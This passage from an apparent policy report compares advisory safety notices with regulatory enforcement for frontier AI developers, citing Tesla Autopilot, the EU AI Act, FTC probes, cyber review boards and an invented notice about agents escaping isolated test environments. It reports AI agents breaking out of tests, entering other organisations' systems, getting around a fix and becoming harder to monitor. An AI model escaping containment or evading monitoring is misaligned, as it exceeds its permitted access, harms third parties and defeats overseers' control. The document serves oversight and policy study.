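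| | NTSB recommendations | NHTSA investigation and recall |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One fatal crash at first, then others | About 1,000 crashes, vehicle tests and research on drivers |
| Time taken | No formal answer after four years | 28 months from opening the investigation to the recall |
| What changed | Some extra driver monitoring, though the advice may not have caused it | More warnings and checks in about two million vehicles |
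| What remained disputed | Whether Tesla should limit where drivers can use Autopilot | Whether Tesla's original controls were inadequate, and whether the new ones worked |

The inquiry into the fix was still open in October 2025, when NHTSA was also asking Tesla why it had reported many crashes late. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) states that some of those crashes had happened several months or more before Tesla reported them.

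The recall accomplished more than the NTSB's letters, but it came six years later and still left out half of what the NTSB had asked for. The NTSB had identified the problem of inattentive drivers early and with far less evidence, but it couldn't make Tesla address it.

### The EU's powers over AI models

The European Commission can act against developers of general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. The AI Act gives it several powers, which it can use in roughly this order:

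1. **Structured dialogue.** The AI Office may discuss its concerns with a developer before it makes a formal request. The European Commission's *Article 91* presents this step as optional.
2. **Information request.** Under Article 91 the Commission can demand documents and information. It must tell the developer its legal basis, its purpose, what it wants and the deadline.
3. **Evaluation.** If the information isn't enough, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it demand access to the model and test it. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing.
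4. **Request for measures.** Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious systemic risk. In the most extreme case, the developer may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. **Fine.** Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The requests in steps 2 and 4 are binding, despite their names. The Commission can fine a developer for ignoring either one, giving misleading information or refusing access to a model, and it doesn't have to complete the other steps first.

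The developer can also negotiate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office may hold another dialogue before it requests measures. If the developer offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. This could suit a developer that accepts a practical fix but doesn't want to admit breaking the law. Tesla's recall worked in a similar way.

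### What the EU has done so far

The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explained. It sent its first information requests on 24 August. Each was titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. EU competition law lets a company decline to answer a "simple" request without being fined, but the AI Act has no such exception.

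More than 30 companies, including several from China, received requests, according to finanzen.at's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Commission asked how the companies kept their models safe, used outside testers and monitored models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in November that all of them had replied, as reported in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

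*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 6 November the Commission sent more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests and entered other organisations' systems. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which ones had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

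OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported incidents under the AI Act. But Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. An order to improve monitoring might fix that, but another information request can't.

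Virkkunen said that information requests always come first and that investigations could follow. In late November the Commission was still gathering information and had announced no fine or restriction. Several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell were urging the Commission to use its other powers if necessary.

The Commission may first have to defend its authority over these incidents. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models that are on the market, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. A developer could challenge that interpretation in court. An authority could publish an advisory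 notice about escaping agents without settling the question first, because the notice would impose no duty.

### The US Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its general power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. It began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed the investigation on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency hadn't said whether it had found any violations.

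In October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency also planned to question senior executives under oath. An advisory body would struggle to get evidence like this from a reluctant company.

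The FTC could act against a company that told customers its agents were safe when its own tests showed otherwise, and a published notice could help by showing what the company knew. But the FTC would find it harder to act against a company that described the risks honestly and released the model anyway.

FTC orders don't always last. In December 2024 the agency finalised a settlement with Rytr, a small company that sold an AI writing assistant. The FTC had alleged that customers could use it to produce large numbers of detailed but false product reviews. The order banned Rytr from selling any service for generating reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, had voted against the settlement. A year later, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC cancelled the order. It said the complaint had not shown a legal violation and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation.

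Ferguson is also leading the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, and seems to take a harder line on escaped agents than he did on fake reviews. He has suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable for the harm if those tests lead to hacks. Companies can't be sure that a future chairman will agree with him.

### Notices and enforcement compared

| | Advisory notice | Enforcement |
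|---|---|---|
| Speed | An authority can publish within days, but the company may never act | The first demand may take weeks, and a final decision often takes years |
| Evidence needed | Good reason to suspect a hazard, even if the cause is uncertain | Enough to establish a breach or serious risk and survive a legal challenge |
| Cost | Mostly the time of a few technical staff | Investigators, lawyers and expert witnesses, with similar costs for the company |
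| Reach over foreign companies | Anyone can read it | Strong if the company does business in the country, weak otherwise |
| Durability | The company can reverse a voluntary change at any time | The duty lasts until an authority or court removes it |
| Effect on candour | The company has less to fear from speaking freely but doesn't have to speak | The company must answer, but its lawyers will probably control what it discloses |

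Enforcement reaches foreign companies better than readers might infer from the table, at least in a market as large as the EU. In May 2026 the Commission fined the Chinese-founded shopping platform Temu €200 million under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products. According to Fakti.bg's *EC: Temu does not adequately check the safety of goods*, in October the Commission accepted Temu's plan to fix some of the violations, gave it four months to carry it out and required an independent audit. Smaller countries have less leverage, because a developer would lose little by withdrawing its model.

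Enforcement orders also don't clearly outlast notices. Rytr's order lasted about a year. A notice can last longer in one sense, because people will still know about the hazard even if a new government withdraws the advice. But that knowledge helps little if the company has already removed the safeguard.

Enforcement can reduce candour without ending it. Tesla reported many crashes late despite a legal duty to report them, and it gave no formal answer to the NTSB, which it had no legal duty to answer. Useful information is therefore not guaranteed with or without a legal duty to provide it.

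Cost matters especially to small authorities. A testing institute could write several notices with the staff and money it would need for one serious legal case. If companies fix some hazards after receiving notices, the regulator can reserve its lawyers for the hazards they are unwilling to fix.

### Does advice work only when enforcement is credible?

Some evidence from workplaces suggests that penalties are important. *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement* (Tompa et al., 2016) found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. However, inspections without penalties include those where inspectors found nothing wrong, and a workplace that was already safe has less room to improve. The review therefore doesn't show that detailed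 advice about a real hazard is useless.

Tesla's behaviour partly supports the claim. NHTSA closed an earlier investigation into Autopilot in January 2017 without finding a defect, so Tesla had little reason to fear the regulator when the NTSB wrote to the company eight months later. Tesla made a significant software change soon after NHTSA opened a new investigation in 2021, and filed the recall only after the agency pressed its concerns in person.

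But the other carmakers answered, though they faced the same regulator and had no duty to reply either. And Tesla had begun to monitor drivers with its cabin cameras in May 2021, before the new investigation. Some advice to AI developers has also worked without any visible threat. CAISI can't punish anyone, yet within one business day OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent.

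The claim is much more convincing for expensive changes. In the earlier invented example, a developer had $20 million worth of reasons to accept a delay that would cost it $120 million. Suppose its worldwide turnover is $30 billion. The maximum EU fine would then be 3% of that, or $900 million. If refusing the delay added a chance q of the maximum fine, the developer would accept the delay when

20 + 900q > 120

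which means q must be more than about 11%. The Commission couldn't fine the company merely for ignoring a notice, so the company would have to believe that ignoring it might lead to a binding request or a finding that it had broken the law. A smaller fine would require a higher probability.

Some notices seem able to work without credible enforcement. But it seems close to necessary when following the advice would cost a company a lot and its leaders don't already agree with it.

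### Is enforcement too slow for AI?

Full enforcement cases often take longer than an AI model stays at the frontier. The Commission began investigating Meta's handling of scam advertisements under the Digital Services Act in April 2024 and did not announce preliminary findings until 3 December 2026, according to *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026). Meta can still defend itself before the Commission makes a final decision. OpenAI and its competitors released several generations of models during those 32 months.

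Regulators can move much faster when they restrict a product first and finish the investigation later. Italy's privacy regulator lifted its halt on ChatGPT after four weeks, once OpenAI had made changes that included new privacy controls for users, but didn't fine the company until December 2024, more than a year and a half later. Measuring only the time to the fine would therefore understate how quickly the regulator got results.

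A regulator that restricts a product before it understands the cause of a problem may take away something useful for no good reason, and the company may never recover its losses, even if it wins in court. An authority can correct a mistaken notice with much less harm done, although the notice may already have damaged the company's reputation.

Slow enforcement is a more serious problem for faults in particular models than for a company's general practices. If the Commission ordered OpenAI to fix one model, OpenAI might have replaced that model before the order took effect. But an order to monitor every agent during cybersecurity tests would still apply to later models.

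Advisory notices aren't necessarily quicker than enforcement. For the public, speed means how soon the hazard is reduced, and a notice that a company ignores doesn't reduce it. The NTSB published its recommendations less than 17 months after the Williston crash, but Tesla's drivers were still waiting for an effective response years later.

### What if the company simply disagrees?

Some companies ignore advice because following it is expensive, others because they think the authority has misjudged the risk. For example, a developer and an authority may both lack decisive evidence and disagree about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

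A notice leaves that decision with the company. This works reasonably well when the company publishes its reasons and the people at risk can choose whether to use the product. It works badly when the main danger is to people who have no dealings with the company, like the victims of a cyberattack.

An enforcer can override the company, but only on grounds the law allows. Under Article 93, the Commission can demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission doesn't need the developer's agreement, although the developer can ask the EU's Court of Justice to review a fine. The FTC is less able to act on a disagreement about future risks, because it must connect the company's conduct to unfairness or deception.

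Enforcement is also difficult when a company doesn't think a fix is necessary, as in Tesla's recall. NHTSA didn't persuade Tesla that its original controls were inadequate, and Tesla designed the remedy itself. Such a company has little reason to do more than the regulator demands, so the regulator has to specify the result it wants and test whether the company has achieved it. For an AI developer, that could mean requiring a safeguard to stop a set percentage of attacks by independent testers, and repeating the tests on each new model.

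## Which bodies could issue such notices to frontier AI developers?

No authority seems to have set up a formal notice scheme for frontier AI developers, but several could. The British and American testing institutes have the expertise, though they depend on the companies they would be warning. Members of the US Congress have proposed independent boards to investigate AI accidents, but Congress hasn't created any. The closest precedent is an American cybersecurity board that persuaded Microsoft to accept severe public criticism. The government dismissed the board's members nine months later.

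### The Cyber Safety Review Board and Microsoft

In May 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of a board, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), to review serious cyberattacks, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set it up the following year as the Cyber Safety Review Board, with members from government and industry. The board couldn't compel anyone to give it evidence, follow its recommendations or reply to them.

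Its best-known report, published in April 2024, was about a break-in at Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. In 2023, hackers linked to China obtained a digital key that Microsoft used to confirm that people had logged in, and used it to read the email of more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary, at 22 organisations. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

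The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the break-in and that its security culture was inadequate. It made 25 recommendations to Microsoft, other cloud companies and the government. One potentially very expensive recommendation was that Microsoft's leaders should consider putting off new cloud features until they had substantially improved security.

The board also got Microsoft to correct its published theory of how the hackers got the key. Microsoft published the theory in September 2023 and told the board two months later that it was inaccurate, but didn't correct it publicly until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. An outside investigation similarly corrected OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face attack.

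Microsoft had no duty to answer the report. But in June 2024 its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised and was acting on all 16 recommendations that applied to it. Microsoft linked part of its executives' pay to security and began publishing progress reports. In the first one, published that September, the company said it had the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on security.

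Tesla gave the NTSB no formal answer for years, whereas Microsoft responded fully because the US government was a victim of the attack and one of its most important customers, and because Smith had to testify publicly before Congress. Microsoft had also started its security programme in November 2023, five months before the report came out, so the report can't have caused all the improvements. Frontier AI developers that sell to governments might feel similar pressure, but a developer with few government customers would have less reason to respond.

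Microsoft wrote the progress reports itself, and the board never published an assessment of them. In July 2025, hackers broke into many organisations through flaws in another Microsoft product, SharePoint, after the company's first fix proved incomplete. The breaches are a reason to want someone other than the company to judge its progress, though they don't show that Microsoft ignored the board, because the product and the flaws were different.

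### What was wrong with the board?

Witnesses at a Senate hearing in January 2024 disagreed about whether the board should have subpoena power. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, opposed it, while Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, supported it. Herr argued that a subpoena could help when a company has profits to protect and the incident is large and complicated (The Washington Times, 2024).

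The Microsoft review seems to support Miller, since the company cooperated without a subpoena. But Microsoft took months to correct a statement it knew was wrong, and a smaller or more defiant company might have refused to talk. The board could also choose cases partly by how likely companies were to cooperate, which would make voluntary access look more reliable than it was.

The second objection was that the board's members came from an industry they had to judge. Its deputy chair, a Google executive, stood aside from the review of Microsoft. Such conflicts are hard to avoid because, as The Washington Times pointed out, cybersecurity experts often move between government and private companies. They would be even harder to avoid in AI, where a small number of developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models best. A rule against anyone with industry experience would probably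 exclude too many of these people, so a ban on current employees and shareholders seems more practical.

The board was also slow to build experience. Wheeler (2024), a security executive who praised the members personally, told the senators that the board had completed only two investigations and had a third under way. She wanted it to conduct more investigations, on harder subjects. A body that publishes one report a year would struggle to warn AI developers about faults in models they might replace within months.

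The board's most serious weakness was legal. An executive order had created it, so Congress had neither fixed its members' terms nor protected them from dismissal. DHS proposed a law to change this, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), but Congress didn't pass it. On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, DHS ended the appointments of everyone on its advisory committees, including this board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies.

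Four Democratic senators later asked DHS to bring the board back, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*. Herr (2024) had told the Senate that aviation investigators also took a long time to become independent. The United States created its first civil aviation investigation body in the 1920s, but the NTSB didn't take its present form until the 1970s, after long arguments over its membership, size and independence. AI may develop too quickly for legislators to take that long.

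### Senator Markey's board

In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could belong to the same party. The technology journalist Derek Johnson (2026) reported in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that the bill was a response to hacks by AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other companies. Markey argued that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies with little incentive to disclose their failures.

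The board would employ engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts, and could subpoena witnesses. It would investigate near misses as well as completed attacks, and look for gaps in federal oversight. Like the ATSB, it would not assign legal fault or liability.

ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* adds that the board would have to publish its findings and recommendations. The board would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for organisations and individuals to report near misses. If this system had existed in May 2026, an OpenAI employee who saw an agent reach the internet without permission might have used it.

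The press accounts of the bill don't mention any duty on a company to answer the board's recommendations. The board could use a subpoena to get a company's records of an attack, but it would need a separate rule to make the company explain whether it will change its practices and why. Without that rule, the board would depend on the company's goodwill after an investigation, as the NTSB does with private companies. The bill's sponsors could fix this by adopting the Australian or British 90-day rule.

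The board's scope would also be narrow. According to Johnson, it would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. ExecutiveGov describes the scope more broadly, as including other systems, "particularly those supporting critical infrastructure". The attack on Hugging Face might qualify under the broader description. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal is less clearly covered because the portal belongs to a foreign government. If a model gave dangerous advice about biological weapons without hacking anything, the board would probably have no reason to investigate.

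Senate confirmation and fixed terms would make the members harder to remove than those of the Cyber Safety Review Board, but not impossible. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, who had both.

### The ROOT CAUSE Act

On 18 November 2026, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced a rival bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to Infosecurity Magazine, the board would find the causes of major cyber incidents and recommend ways to prevent them. It couldn't make rules or punish anyone, and it wouldn't decide who was legally at fault.

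The bill would require a majority vote before the board opened an investigation. The board would also have to publish its criteria for choosing cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. These rules would make it harder for a chair to target or protect a company for political reasons. They could also delay an urgent warning unless staff could publish a preliminary notice before the vote.

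Infosecurity Magazine reports that the bill has rules on access to information, but neither the magazine nor ExecutiveGov mentions a subpoena power, a duty to reply or a requirement to publish the board's reports. The publication requirement matters most for non-binding advice, because if the board could send its recommendations only to the developer, customers and competitors would learn nothing from them.

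CISA would be a convenient home in some ways. It already warns the public about software flaws, and in May 2026 it joined other American agencies and counterparts in four countries in publishing guidance on securing AI agents. But it has lost many of its staff, shrinking from nearly 3,400 people to roughly 2,200, according to a statement by Representative James Walkinshaw relayed by Newsroom America. One of the other Republican bills introduced that day would create a pilot programme to bring AI specialists into CISA from companies, universities and national laboratories. Those recruits could help the new board, although some might have worked for the developers it was investigating.

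A third proposal, Senator Mark Warner's bill, has had less attention. It would require the Commerce Department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within 90 days of becoming law. The text published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026) gives seats to people chosen by the Commerce Secretary and the heads of the national standards institute and CISA, among others. Members chosen by serving officials would probably be less independent of the government than those in Markey's proposal.

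All of these bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, so their sponsors may have to reintroduce them. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, according to *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026). *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats have since said they plan to investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing existing laws. The election should help Markey's bill, but the ROOT CAUSE Act, which has a sponsor from each party, might be easier to get past a Republican president.

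### The testing institutes

AISI and CAISI could start issuing notices much sooner than a new board could. They already employ people who can find weaknesses in frontier models, and developers have fixed flaws that the two bodies reported privately. Neither would need a new law to publish advice.

The main problem for these institutes is that they depend on developers for access. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that testing a frontier model requires access to the model, up-to-date methods and developers' own talent, and argues that the US government currently has none of these and has to get them from the companies. A developer that disliked a public notice could give the institute less time with its next model, or an older version of that model.

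CAISI has published criticism without needing anyone's permission. In September 2025 it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that agents built on the most secure one were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to hijack them. This report was close to an advisory notice. But DeepSeek couldn't withhold models that anyone could already download, and CAISI had little relationship with the company to lose. Publishing equally blunt criticism of OpenAI or Anthropic would be a better test of CAISI's independence.

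More recent American policy hasn't removed this dependence. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes this access as voluntary. The order also calls for a classified process to assess the models, so officials might learn more about a hazard but be unable to tell the public.

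CAISI is part of a powerful department, Commerce. In the same month, the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two of its models. The department lifted the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider. After that, a developer might take CAISI's advice more seriously. It might also wonder whether a technical finding could be used as an excuse for a political decision, and tell the testers less.

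OpenAI has proposed making CAISI's tests compulsory before a model's release. Under its plan, CAISI couldn't block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI didn't finish in time. CAISI would therefore be an advisory body with guaranteed access, which would solve much of the problem. However, it would develop its testing methods with the companies it tested, and Khan warns that the most technically capable company could heavily influence such a body.

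AISI is in a similar position in Britain. It is part of the science and technology ministry, which also wants AI companies to invest in the country, and no law gives AISI a right to see their models.

Australia's government announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, in the industry department and with about A$30 million of funding. The institute is newer and smaller than the other two, so it may need to rely on their tests. But Australia has an unusually good opportunity to introduce safety advisory notices, because it is already planning a law to create an AI regulator. Legislators could copy the ATSB's notices and the duty to answer recommendations, which Australian officials have used for years.

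### The EU's scientific panel

Under the European Union's AI Act, a scientific panel of experts can warn the AI Office, but not the developer, about a general-purpose model. Article 90 lets the panel send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or is powerful enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules. Article 68 requires the panel's members to be independent of AI developers and forbids them to take instructions from anyone.

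Under the EU AI Act, an alert from the scientific panel must name a contact at the developer and explain the facts and the reasons for concern. The European Commission can then use its enforcement powers. The Act doesn't require the panel to publish the alert or the developer to answer it.

The panel is therefore well placed to advise a regulator but not to warn the industry. If the panel learned that several models shared a fault, the AI Office would have to decide whether to tell other developers. The panel also has no power to obtain evidence itself, though it can ask the Commission to request information from a developer. The EU could fairly easily turn an alert into an advisory notice by having the AI Office publish a version without confidential details and invite the developer to reply.

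### The candidates compared

| Body | Independence | Access to evidence | Technical staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Safety Review Board (members dismissed in 2025) | Part of DHS, with some members from industry | Voluntary | Part-time experts with official support | Published its reports |
| Markey's board (proposed) | Five confirmed members with fixed terms | Subpoenas | Engineers, malware and forensic experts | Must publish findings and recommendations |
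| ROOT CAUSE board (proposed) | Part of CISA, with rules on conflicts of interest | Rules planned, but no reported subpoena power | Would depend on a smaller CISA | No reported duty to publish |
| AISI | Part of a British ministry | Voluntary | Strong | Can publish, but needs companies' continued cooperation |
| CAISI | Part of the US Commerce Department | Voluntary, except for models anyone can download | Strong, but relies on developers' methods | Can publish, within limits on classified and confidential material |
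| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Part of the industry department | Voluntary | New and small | Can publish |
| EU scientific panel | Independent experts | Through the Commission | Outside specialists | Sends alerts to the AI Office |

No known rule, existing or planned, requires a developer to answer advice from any of these bodies. Markey's board looks best for investigating a serious hack, mainly because it wouldn't need the company's permission. AISI and CAISI are better suited to warning about weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, since they see some models before release.

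### Should the same body advise and give orders?

Investigators without enforcement powers may get franker answers. Just as important, investigators who are independent of the regulator can criticise it. The NTSB began inside the US Transportation Department in 1967, and Congress made it independent in the 1970s because it had to be able to judge the department's agencies. The board has since made many recommendations that the aviation regulator didn't want to follow.

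The Cyber Safety Review Board could not choose what to investigate. Biden ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers got into federal agencies through a tampered software update. DHS instead had it study a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, saying that others had already examined SolarWinds closely. That may have been a sensible choice, but a full review of SolarWinds would have examined how DHS's own cybersecurity agency, CISA, missed the attack, so outsiders couldn't be sure that DHS had given its real reason. The ROOT CAUSE board would face the same doubts if an AI incident exposed a mistake by CISA.

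Critics of purely advisory bodies think the power to stop a dangerous release matters more than all this. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that voluntary testing can't replace national security oversight. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes his bill, which would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review powerful models for up to 60 days. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the models. This would make the recommendations nearly orders, although a developer could release its model if the government missed its deadline.

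Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants DHS to be able to order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But his bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack that happened days before it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies to incidents outside structured testing and to systems that a company offers to others, while the attack began in a test of a model OpenAI hadn't released.

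Legislators have good reason to define such a severe power narrowly, so some gaps of this kind are hard to avoid. An advisory body can have a much wider remit because its mistakes do less damage.

Having two bodies could also be impractical, because few people can investigate a frontier model well and developers can usually pay them more than a government can. Splitting these people between an investigator and a regulator might leave both bodies too weak, especially in a smaller country such as Australia. The two could share laboratories and some technical staff, as long as the regulator couldn't use what developers told the investigator in confidence and couldn't stop the investigator from publishing. These protections seem more important than separate offices.

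## How would a notice, its reply and their publication work in practice?

In this invented example, an authority investigates AI safety problems but can't punish anyone. In February 2027, its staff test models for two developers, Alder and Cedar, and find that AI agents can reach the internet from test environments that should be isolated. Both companies use the same download tool, which lets agents install software but also forwards some other requests. The authority has no evidence that an agent has used this route to enter anyone else's systems. Two more developers, Birch and Rowan, run similar tests, but the authority doesn't know whether they have the same problem.

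### Choosing whom to warn

The authority could write only to Alder and Cedar, which would find a letter about their own test environments hard to ignore. But Birch and Rowan would learn nothing from it. If the authority then published the letter, Alder and Cedar would be worse off for having given it access, and might give it less next time.

So the authority addresses its notice to every developer that runs agents in isolated environments, and emails it to all four companies. It also tells Alder and Cedar privately what it found at each. The drawback of a general notice is that any reader can assume it is about another company.

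### The text of the notice

> **Safety advisory notice 2027-03 (invented example)**
>
> **To developers that run AI agents in isolated test environments**
>
> Agents may be able to reach the internet from environments that should be isolated.
>
> **What happened:** In February 2027 we found this weakness at more than one developer. We have no evidence that an agent has used it to enter another organisation's systems.
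>
> **Why it happened:** A tool for downloading software probably also forwards other requests. We are still investigating.
>
> **Our advice:** We encourage developers to:
>
> 1. test whether agents can reach any address that the test doesn't need
> 2. search their records since 1 September 2026 for unexpected outside connections
> 3. tell the owner of any system that an agent entered without permission.
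>
> **Replies:** You don't have to follow this advice or reply to it. If you choose to reply, please do so by 31 March and tell us whether you have fixed the problem, are not affected, disagree, or are still investigating (and until when). Please explain how you know. We will publish your reply, or record that we haven't received one. Please mark anything that is confidential or could help an attacker, and give your reasons.

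The layout and the verb "encourage" come from the ATSB's notices. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66% on the scale in the ATSB's *Investigation report terminology*. With such a scale, the authority can warn developers early without claiming to be sure of the cause.

The ATSB's recent notices don't invite a reply, so the reply is new. The fixed options make replies easy to compare, and the request for an explanation makes an empty answer more obvious. But gathering evidence takes developers time, and some may decide that saying nothing is safer.

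### How long should the warning stay private?

The authority emails the notice on 1 March and publishes it on 15 March. Two weeks is much less than the 90 days that Google's Project Zero gives software makers. But an agent could enter a stranger's system while the notice is unpublished, and the stranger can't take precautions without knowing about the danger. A developer can also block a connection much faster than it can retrain a model.

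A short deadline may lead to a hurried fix, like the one in July 2026 that OpenAI's agents got around within days. The authority therefore offers two more weeks to any developer that stops the affected tests while it works on a fix. If an agent enters another organisation's systems in the meantime, the authority publishes immediately.

All four developers get the notice on the same day, which doesn't always happen. In 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, which relays reports of software flaws, warned seven AI developers about two ways around their models' safety rules. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) shows that five had 50 days before publication, Meta had 38, and X had 17. A company with less time is less likely to have a fix or a considered reply ready, so it would be unfair to compare its public record with the others'.

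### What should the authority leave out?

The published notice doesn't name the download tool or explain how to get through it. The four developers receive those details privately.

Coroners in England and Wales make similar decisions. When a death reveals a risk of further deaths, a coroner must send a report to whoever could reduce the risk, and the recipient must reply. Under the *Prevention of Future Deaths Reports Publication Policy* (2026), the Chief Coroner's office normally publishes the report and the reply but removes little-known information that could help someone cause a death, such as the name of a novel substance. It may keep a detail if readers would struggle to understand the lesson without it. If a report would make no sense after the cuts, the office publishes a brief note on its topic instead.

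Leaving out the tool's name is a serious drawback because a small developer that uses the tool may not realise the notice applies to it. The authority therefore asks the tool's maker for a fix and plans to name the tool once users can install the fix. Until then, it gives the name to any developer that asks and can prove its identity.

Developers may also want to remove trade secrets from their replies. The Chief Coroner expects recipients to raise any objections to publication when they reply, to avoid a separate delay. The authority follows the same rule but makes the final decision on what to remove, and marks each cut with a reason such as "security detail" or "trade secret." Otherwise a company could hide an embarrassing fact unnoticed by calling it a trade secret.

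### Three replies and a silence

- **Alder has fixed the problem.** It blocked the route on 4 March, ran 300 tests, and found that no agent could get out. Its records since September show 11 unexpected connections, all to public web pages.
- **Birch says it isn't affected.** It doesn't use the tool, and its own test on 10 March found no other way out.
- **Cedar disagrees with the advice.** It already knew about the route and leaves it open because full isolation would make its tests less realistic. Its monitoring stops any agent that tries to log in to an outside system. In 50 trials, it stopped all 50.
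- **Rowan doesn't reply**, even after the authority sends a reminder on 7 April.

Birch's reply is useful because Birch tested for other routes. If it had said only that it didn't use the tool, "not affected" might have meant very little. In the 2025 case, the CERT Coordination Center recorded DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by one of the flaws, although the center's own description of that flaw listed DeepSeek's model among those affected. DeepSeek had replied that this was an ordinary way of getting around a model's restrictions, not a fault in the system's architecture. So DeepSeek's disagreement was partly about what counted as a vulnerability.

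The authority publishes Cedar's objection in full. It adds that Cedar ran the trials with an older model, and that a newer one might be better at avoiding the monitoring. The Chief Coroner is stricter and may refuse to publish a reply that disputes the coroner's decision to write the report, because a judge's decision should be challenged in court. This restriction makes less sense for technical advice, because the authority may be wrong and Cedar has no order to appeal against.

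### Could a reply be used in a lawsuit?

Alder's frankness could be expensive if one of its 11 connections turns out to have damaged somebody's website and the owner sues. The owner could use Alder's letter to help show that the company had missed the connections for months. American courts usually don't accept a repair made after an injury as proof of negligence, but they generally let claimants use a company's own statements against it.

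The U.S. Code rule that kept the NTSB's reports out of the Tesla trial does not cover letters that companies send to the board. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) also distinguishes the board's report, which gives the probable cause, from the investigator's factual report, which lawyers can use.

Even with this rule, people argue about where the protection ends. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which one side argued that facts from an NTSB investigation were admissible. The court still excluded the board's report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

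Limited-use protection restrains only regulators, so replies to a new AI authority would have no protection in lawsuits unless legislators provided it. To keep the company safe, Alder's lawyers might therefore reduce its reply to "We have addressed this issue," which would be useless to other readers.

Legislators could keep replies out of damages cases but let claimants obtain the underlying records. The website's owner could still prove what happened, though it would have to find the evidence itself. This seems a reasonable tradeoff for informative replies, as long as companies can't hide a record from a court by attaching it to a reply.

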